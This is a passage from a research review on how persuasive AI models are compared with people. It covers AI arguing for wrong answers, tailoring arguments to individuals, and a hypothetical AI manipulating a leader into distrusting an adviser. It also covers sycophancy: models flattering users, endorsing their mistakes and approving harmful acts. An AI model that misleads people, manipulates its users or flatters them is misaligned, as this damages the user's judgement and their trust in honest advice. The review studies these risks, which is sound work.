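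Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give something, and those who gave were also more generous. The donations were real, and the canvassers were professionals at this task. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than dismissing an adviser or delaying a product, and we can't tell from this experiment how well AI would persuade people to make harder choices.

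### When the AI argues for something false

A quiz can show how often AI leads people into error, which these experiments can't do because opinions on policy are rarely simply right or wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some answered alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned money for success or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

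Participants chose the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1% when a person did. They chose a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a person did. People who worked alone got about 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a person argued for the wrong answers and 55% when Claude did.

Claude's larger lead when arguing for falsehoods is worrying, but the study's design may explain part of it. People who already answer 70% of questions correctly can be misled on more questions than they can be helped on. The human persuaders also made a fairly weak effort despite the money on offer, writing an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

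A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, replicated only part of the result. DeepSeek had no clear lead over people overall or when arguing for the truth, but it did better when arguing for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. The follow-up was a weaker test because the researchers recruited no new human persuaders and compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's lead came partly from using confident words such as "absolutely" and "completely". This does not seem to explain AI's advantage in general, because in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI was more persuasive than the humans even though it used fewer such words.

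Participants in the quiz gradually became more wary of AI. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but that lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After participants had firmly resisted one of its wrong suggestions, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People may be less forgiving of an AI than of a person when they notice it is wrong, which would give some protection to leaders who can spot its errors.

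*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. In the last discussion, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%.

Some students saw the correct answer after every discussion. If the AI had been right in the first four discussions, it talked 67% of these students out of their correct answer in the fifth. If it had been wrong in all four, it succeeded with 21%. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference. It succeeded 38% of the time after being consistently right and 48% after being consistently wrong.

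This is about as close as laboratory research has come to Rushing's scenario, in which a politician follows an AI's bad advice because its earlier advice was good. It supports Rushing in one respect, since people who had seen the AI succeed were open to a false claim they would otherwise probably have rejected. But trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. This suggests that, contrary to Rushing's scenario, an AI may not need months of good advice to win a leader's trust, only to avoid errors the leader can see. Much strategic advice can't be clearly judged right or wrong for years, so even a poor adviser could remain influential.

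Another experiment by Jones and colleagues, which compared the AI model GPT-5 with human advisers, is the most recent to replicate AI's lead. People chose the answer GPT-5 argued for in 83% of discussions, and the answer the human adviser argued for in 65%. The human advisers were ordinary paid participants who often had to defend an answer they had not chosen themselves, so they were much easier to beat than champion debaters. Of the people who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI, so its success evidently did not depend on passing for human.

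A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 succeeded in the final discussion 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right only half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or that the human advisers explained even correct answers too badly to earn much credit.

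### Why earlier comparisons found no difference

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. They measured the difference in standard deviations, which let them average results from different scales. The average difference was 0.02 in AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.

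The meta-analysis and the newer results are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. The search for studies in the meta-analysis ended in May 2025, before the experiments with debaters began. Five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In seven of the twelve, participants read one fixed message, usually under 200 words, and had no conversation.

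AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume, which a short fixed message takes away. Human authors can also spend as long as they like writing one. The slowed AI was similarly limited, and it only drew with the coached debaters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* likewise found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message by the same model. The choice of human opponents can't explain AI's larger lead in the newer experiments, because those opponents were much stronger, which should have made the lead smaller.

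This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't confirm it. Results varied widely across the seven studies, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference between conversations and fixed messages when they compared the two directly. The difference became significant when they considered format, model and topic together, but twelve results are too few to separate the effects of three factors reliably. The same analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

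Two of the same researchers later helped repeat the analysis using an AI system. In *AutoSynthesis* (July 2026), Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues reported an average difference of 0.14 in AI's favour across eight studies, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.23. They describe this as similar to the earlier result, but the new interval excludes zero and the old one did not, so the finding has changed from no sign of an AI advantage to a slight one. The new figure doesn't deserve much weight either, because the system wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred, and the studies' results varied even more than before.

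The experiments with debaters and canvassers are a better guide than the meta-analysis for a leader who chats with a current model. The meta-analysis may still be about right for a short briefing note, where an AI can't simply say more than a human author.

### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

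*The Levers of Political Persuasion* followed people up sooner, after one month, and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The studies used different models and participants, so their results can't be combined to trace a single rate of decline. Together, though, they suggest that more than half of the effect fades within a month and most of the rest within a year.

This fading is more reassuring for slow decisions than for quick ones. Someone who decides over many months, with other sources of advice, would be nearly back to their original view. An executive who approves a release on the afternoon of the conversation acts while the effect is strongest, and may not be able to reverse the decision once the effect fades. An executive who talks to the same assistant every day also never gets months away from it. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or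 increase it, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

### From paid volunteers to people in power

AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 percentage points among participants who knew more about an issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. This modest reduction is mildly encouraging for leaders, who usually know their own field well. But the better-informed participants knew more only relative to other members of the public, and a chief executive who has worked on a problem for a decade is well outside that range of knowledge.

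The experiments used paid volunteers who talked to strangers, and they took place entirely in text. Advisers usually speak to leaders in person, where their standing and rapport might count for more. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that human persuaders might do better face to face, although they point to research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. They also note that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

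The chat software may also have limited the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Both rules were reasonable; pasting, for example, would have let people use AI-written answers. But a lobbyist who visits a minister can bring a forty-page briefing, and could have an AI help write it. If AI is more persuasive mainly because it presents more material, such preparation should narrow the gap.

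Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, directing people's attention and shaping what everyone takes for granted, and a single short conversation tests very little of this. Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, also expects influence to be harder to achieve in the real world than in experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

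These doubts mean the experiments could either overstate or understate AI's influence in practice. In ordinary life a persuader has to get someone's attention first, and most people would not discuss policy with a chatbot for fifteen minutes unless they were paid. That is a serious obstacle for an AI trying to sway a whole electorate, but hardly one for an assistant that an executive already consults all day. The experiments also did not let the AI control what else people read, and such control is central to Rushing's scenario.

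These studies also differ from real advice in that each conversation had only one persuader, so nobody heard an AI argue for a policy and a skilled person argue against it before deciding. A leader who meets with rival advisers can test their arguments against one another. No one has studied how an AI with a lead of four or five points over a champion debater would do in such a meeting. It might lose most of its influence, or it might win by producing more claims than the others could answer.

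## Whether tailoring to one person makes AI more persuasive

So far, telling an AI about the person it is talking to has made it only slightly more persuasive, if at all. This weakens one part of Rushing's account, in which the AI fits its claims to the politician's existing opinions. But no experiment has used an assistant that had read someone's mail and advised them for months, and tailoring might help such an assistant more.

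### When tailoring can help

Tailoring helps only if different messages work best on different people. The persuader must also be able to predict which message will work best on whom.

Suppose an AI is used to persuade executives to delay a product, and it can argue either that an early launch would cost too much or that it would damage the company's reputation. Half of the executives care more about cost. In this invented example, the cost argument moves them by 12 percentage points and the reputation argument moves them by 6. For the other half, the effects are reversed. An AI with no information about the executives can use the cost argument on all of them, for an average effect of 9 points. An AI that always picks the right argument gets 12, so perfect tailoring adds 3 points. Each mistake reduces the effect on that executive by 6 points, so the gain shrinks quickly as mistakes become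 more common.

| Executives the AI reads correctly | Average effect (pp) | Gain over one argument for everyone (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | 8.4 | −0.6 |

The gain from tailoring also depends on how much people differ. If the right argument moved people by 9.5 points and the wrong one by 8.5, even perfect tailoring would add only half a point. If 80% of the executives cared more about cost, giving everyone the cost argument would move them by 10.8 points on average, so an AI that identified the priorities of 80% of them correctly would gain nothing by tailoring.

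The AI could also make both arguments to everyone, which is realistic because it can write so much in a short conversation. If that moved every executive by 11 points, perfect tailoring would add only one point, and tailoring with 80% accuracy would do slightly worse than making both arguments.

### Early signs of a gain

Much of the evidence that tailoring works comes from older models. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT to write short advertisements and appeals for particular personalities. For instance, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet". The researchers asked 120 people which ad was more effective, and gave them a personality questionnaire. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts.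 The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. A second experiment with 471 people gave similar results, even when participants knew that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities.

This is good evidence that people differ in what appeals to them, but weaker evidence that tailoring beats an ordinary message, because these experiments compared tailored ads with ads written for the opposite personality. In the example with the executives, the right argument beats the wrong one by 6 points, but beats a single argument for everyone by only 3. Participants also only rated the ads and did not have to buy anything. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise relied on ratings, and reported that people found real political ads more persuasive when the text suited their level of openness.

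Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured opinions before and after a live debate. They paired 900 participants with GPT-4 or with one another for about ten minutes, on topics such as school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The information did not detectably help human opponents.

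In September 2026, a calculation error led Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues to withdraw their claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the six facts than without them. Their *Author Correction* (2026) estimates that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit from tailoring and with none.

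### Larger tests against a generic message

A better test compares a tailored message with the best message that the same AI can write for anybody. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) did this with GPT-4 and 8,587 people in the United States in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Most participants read a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. GPT-4 wrote some messages using between one and nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party, some using false facts, and some using none.

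The generic messages moved people by 6.2 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages could easily be due to chance, but the wrongly tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Each extra fact about the person added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

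On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved people by 5.6 points and wrongly tailored ones by 1.0, so it mattered whether GPT-4 had the right facts. But the generic message moved people most, by 8.4 points. This resembles the case in which the AI makes both arguments to every executive. People differ, and the AI can partly tell them apart, but it would still be more persuasive without using information about them.

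Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations for the lack of a gain from tailoring. The strongest argument may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may be right about the average member of a group but treat every member as a stereotype, which could put people off. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), addressed to two of the researchers behind the personality experiments, they agreed that a gain might well appear with better models or methods.

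Other comparisons also suggest that AI doesn't need tailoring to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), AI ads tailored to personality roughly tied with human ads, at 51.1% to 48.9%, while AI ads built on general principles such as authority and scarcity beat human ads 59.1% of the time. The paper's two experiments used different kinds of ad, so they don't show that tailoring made the AI's ads worse.

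*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did find a gain, and its much larger sample allowed a precise estimate. The researchers tried three methods. In the first, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations that included this information and nine facts about each person's background and politics. In the third, a second model used the same information to pick the most persuasive reply. The effect without tailoring was 8.5 percentage points, and tailoring added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

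The untailored AI could also respond to what people told it during the conversation, so the 0.43 points are the added effect of having information about them beforehand.

The researchers take this small gain as support for the view that most people respond similarly to the same message. But the gain would also be small if the AI were bad at predicting which argument works on whom. In the example with the executives, the gain is the gap between the right and wrong arguments multiplied by however much the AI's accuracy exceeds 50%. A gain of 0.43 points could therefore come from a gap of about 0.9 points and perfect prediction, or from a gap of 4.3 points and an AI that is right 60% of the time. If people mostly respond alike, reading a leader's mail will make an AI little more persuasive, but if the AI was just bad at telling people apart, it could make it much more persuasive.

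### Wrong guesses and obvious tailoring

Experiments from 2026 show in more detail when tailoring fails. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote appeals of up to 280 characters for cancer charities. The researchers divided participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six appeals: two written for their own group, two for a very different group and two for anybody. Participants could then share a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

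In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, each correctly tailored appeal received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic appeal and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one. Correct tailoring raised about a quarter of a cent more per appeal.

Even that gain may not be due to AI, since these averages combine human and AI appeals. The AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, but the second had new human writers, who wrote their tailored appeals for people like themselves. In both experiments, correct tailoring did not raise participants' ratings of how persuasive the AI's appeals were, and wrong tailoring lowered them.

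Tailoring can also backfire when the AI has the right facts about a person. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended for a fictional city. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. With some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of their background, and drew analogies with their work, studies or hobbies. Tailoring reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale when its tone was neutral. Tailoring did not weaken the effect when the assistant was also warm, with praise and emojis, but that combination was no more persuasive than a neutral assistant that did not tailor.

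Tailoring made no detectable difference to decisions. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, whichever assistant they had talked to. The researchers suggest that the analogies may have diluted the argument, or that tailoring and praise may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The arguments were the same for everyone, so the experiment tested only how the assistant presented them. An AI that knew an executive well could choose different arguments without saying why.

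Yazan and colleagues also cite political research by Lin and colleagues as a warning that, without an untailored comparison group, researchers can easily credit tailoring with persuasion that would have happened anyway. In three experiments, all the chatbots tailored their answers, and a later analysis ranked tailoring as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not tailor, and found no significant difference in persuasion between tailored and untailored chatbots.

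### Reading the body

An AI might be more persuasive if it reacts to how a person feels during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. Each person had four conversations, and the chatbot received the measurements in two of them. Participants did not learn that the chatbot could receive their measurements until after the second conversation. In the first two conversations, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it did not.

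Across all the conversations, when the chatbot had the measurements, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its side on a seven-point scale. That is nearly a tenth of the scale's range and would be a far larger gain than any other recent experiment has found. But the study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be tiny.

The measurements may not have caused the effect, because the chatbot that received them was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt. The comparison chatbot received neither the measurements nor the instructions. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the measurements, which may have made it sound more confident. In a preliminary test, judges rarely saw the chatbot adapt to emotion unless it had both the measurements and the instructions, but that test did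 not measure persuasion.

In most of the studies where tailoring seemed to help, the AI wrote only short messages. Wei and colleagues limited GPT-4 Turbo to two sentences at a time, Salvi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and the charity appeals were the length of a social media post. A message that short has to rely on one argument, so it matters which one the AI picks. In a longer exchange, the AI can make several arguments, and listeners can respond to whichever suits them. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it would help explain why tailoring added so little in the longer political conversations, which are closer to how an executive would use an assistant.

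### Months of mail and conversation

None of these AIs had previously interacted with the people they talked to. The closest evidence on long-term interaction comes from experiments that lasted days or weeks, but in those the AI was not arguing for anything in particular.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version was given summaries of earlier conversations, another was given a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. Over the five days, people felt closer to all three versions, thought them more competent and became more willing to take their advice. The two tailored versions did not score higher than the third, and after the first conversation people were less willing to take their advice. The version that used summaries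 had none at that point, so its instructions to personalise may themselves have put people off.

There were some hints that memory might matter later. At the end, participants judged the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object. Those who had used the version with memory accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions than those who had used the untailored version, but no more of the impossible ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they measured so many outcomes that the difference could easily be chance. The rate at which people revealed personal details also grew faster with the version with memory. If that continued for months, people would tell an assistant with memory more about themselves than they would tell one without it.

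*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) covered 20 daily sessions. According to Akbulut and colleagues, access to past conversations did not make the AI more appealing, but people who talked to an AI with that access saw it more as a friend than a tool. An executive might take advice more readily from an AI that felt like a friend, though the experiment did not test this.

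Tailoring might also work gradually, by improving people's overall impression of an AI. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people to recall moments from the past week and rate messages encouraging exercise that GPT-4o would have sent them. Fitting a message to someone's personality did not improve its rating, but people who saw a higher share of such messages rated the messages they received as more appropriate and professional. That share depended partly on when the model chose to send a message, so this is only a correlation, and the researchers did not measure whether participants exercised more.

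Researchers are now building AI persuaders for longer relationships. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for conversations over several years that records what it discussed with each persona, how much the persona trusts it, which strategies worked and what the persona conceded. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), where an AI judge scores the dialogues, persuaders scored significantly higher when they had the client's full profile. However, in longer conversations, personalisation scores stopped rising sooner than persuasion scores. These scores are weak evidence of how people would respond, because an AI judge may score a message highly for looking well tailored.

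A real assistant would probably gain more from tailoring. It can see from an executive's mail which arguments have persuaded them before, which should predict their reactions better than age or party does. It can also learn from its own attempts. In the example with the executives, suppose the AI guesses at first but can see whether its argument worked. It gains nothing on the first decision and 3 points on each later one, an average of 2.7 points over ten decisions. Real reactions would be harder to read, and someone who cares about cost in one decision may care about reputation in the next.

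The assistant could also find arguments that would work on nobody else. An executive who still regrets rushing an earlier product might respond strongly to a reminder of it. The experiments mostly tailored messages to broad groups, so they may greatly underestimate how much people's responses to such personal arguments differ. Akbulut and colleagues say that access to email archives or calendars could have different effects from the summaries they tested.

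Tailoring could still add little to an argument about a product or a public policy, because a good generic argument may already be nearly as persuasive. If a product has a serious fault, the case for delaying it is much the same whoever hears it. A capable AI can present that case in full, and a listener who needs something more can ask. An executive could also become suspicious if the AI obviously used private information.

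Experiments on public issues are less convincing as evidence about decisions involving people. In Rushing's story, the AI wants a politician to distrust an adviser, and it has no generic argument to use. It has to know what the adviser recommended, who has complained about them and what the politician already half suspects. The argument is made from this private information, and the experiments provide little evidence of how persuasive that would be.

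## How much models flatter users and whether flattery changes decisions

Giving an AI model information about a user adds little to its persuasiveness, but makes it more likely to agree with the user's mistakes. Nearly every model researchers have compared favours the user's side to some degree. It is less clear how much this changes decisions. In personal conflicts, people who heard validation from an AI felt surer they were right than people who heard criticism. Across a wide range of other choices, a mildly sycophantic AI moved people away from their first leaning, probably because it also mentioned things they had overlooked.

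### Why models learn to agree

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues were the first to show clearly that chatbots in public use are sycophantic. They found the behaviour in all five assistants they tested, and traced it partly to raters preferring answers that match the user's views. People and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. That is understandable, since a rater who shares the user's mistake, or has no time to check it, will see an agreeable answer as a good one.

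On average, people seem to have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with them. In research at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three large datasets of people's choices between answers. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

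The exceptions matter more for advice. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So whether human judgements teach a model to flatter may depend heavily on who gives them and what the developer asks for. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the study that introduced ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, also found that preferred answers were only slightly more sycophantic in four sets of comparisons.

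Training can amplify a small preference. Some developers have an AI judge grade answers against written criteria, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make such a judge reward sycophancy. They did not mention sycophancy to the model that wrote the criteria, but its criteria for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on criteria favouring one of the values and others on criteria favouring its opposite. After 10 training steps, the copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the others. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). Values picked at random had no consistent effect, so the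 experiment shows that criteria based on appealing values can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of AI flattery is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

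The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's early assessment, and it did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward signal.

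Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. By the Sunday after the release, the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about a day. It later promised to block launches over personality or behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

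About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so OpenAI heard about the problem quickly. A milder shift might have lasted much longer, particularly if users enjoyed it. A company could miss a similar shift if senior staff who try a new model before release rate it highly partly because it agrees with them.

### Stored profiles and warm personalities

Sycophancy also depends on what a model knows about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. The profile increased the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was the match between profile and sender rather than the extra text.

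All 14 models became more agreeable when given a profile, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Before they were given one, their rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. An executive's choice of model could therefore matter more than whether it has a memory. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures show how widely models can vary and are not current scores.

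The profile had a smaller effect when a long conversation separated it from the question, but the effect did not disappear. Even without a profile, conversations about someone's life and opinions raised inappropriate agreement. A long exchange about mathematics, science and coding slightly lowered it. An assistant that has spent months on an executive's plans and worries would have plenty of personal material, although real memory is messier than a paragraph about an invented person.

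Models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from senders who seemed to have little openness to disagreement, compared with 14% from senders who seemed very open to it. A leader who announces a firm decision before asking for comments may therefore get the least pushback, even though that is when it would help most. Adding a profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points whether the stakes were medium or high.

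Making a model friendlier can also make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer responses. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' on tasks that included factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. In an announcement of the results, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) put that increase at 40%, so a model that had endorsed 20 out of 100 false beliefs would endorse 28.

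The warm models still did well on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Isley and colleagues had shown that a reply can be tactful and still tell people they are in the wrong, but training a model to be warm evidently doesn't guarantee that its replies will do both.

### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, compares how often models and people approve of what someone asking for advice has done or plans to do. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human replies were mostly popular Reddit comments, with a few from professional advice columnists.

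The paper's abstract reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, a gap measured in percentage points. In the detailed results in the study's preprint, people approved 39% of the time and the models between 77% and 94%, with an average of 87%, so the models were more than twice as likely to approve. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only about 58%.

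These rates leave out replies that took no clear side, which made up around 70% for both people and models. Across all replies, the models clearly approved in about 25% of cases and people in 12%. The gap was wider for disapproval, which people clearly expressed in 19% of their replies and the models in only 3%. Someone who took 30 such questions to an AI might hear one clear objection, compared with about six from Reddit users.

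Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. One writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called the writer's "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable. A third collection had 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models approved of the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side.

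Popular Reddit comments are probably blunter than advice from a friend, and certainly blunter than what many subordinates would tell a chief executive, so the models might look less sycophantic beside those advisers. The tests also date from March to August 2025. But a later comparison suggests that the tendency to side with the user is widespread. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent standard questions to 54 models from eight companies, each time stating which option the user favoured. Every model gave more reasons for that option than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend after 2024, so models did not seem to be getting much better or worse.

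### Validation in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how validation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with an AI over eight exchanges. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising.

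| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, discussed with an AI | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The changes are in points on a seven-point scale, and each compares people who received validation with people who received criticism. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions about them. Even in these conflicts, validation made people feel about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.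 The researchers did not check later whether they made peace.

One possible reason is that the validating AI kept people's attention on themselves. In the live conversations, it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical AI. If a chief executive is in a dispute with the board, leaving out the board's view could do more harm than any compliment.

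In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but approval affected their judgement just as much when they thought it came from an AI. A warm tone didn't change the effect either.

Participants trusted the validating AI 6% to 9% more than the critical one and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In written comments after the live conversations, they described the two AIs as objective or unbiased about equally often, in 7% and 8% of cases. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also more affected by its approval, so an executive who turns to an AI because it has no stake in office politics might be especially susceptible to its flattery.

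An important limitation of these experiments is that everyone received advice. In the live conversations, the researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. They also deliberately chose conflicts in which reasonable people could support either side. The experiment therefore can't show whether validation made people surer of themselves, criticism made them less sure, or both. It also can't show which group ended up with the more accurate view. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

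The validating AI was realistic. When the researchers gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, both approved at rates much closer to the validating AI's than to the critical AI's. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people would judge themselves differently if ordinary models were much more critical, but they don't show that people would be better off with no AI.

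### Advice that moves people back

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who received no advice. Their 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that earlier researchers had compiled. In one, they could send part of $3 to a stranger. In others, they divided money between savings and the stock market, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most decisions affected participants' pay.

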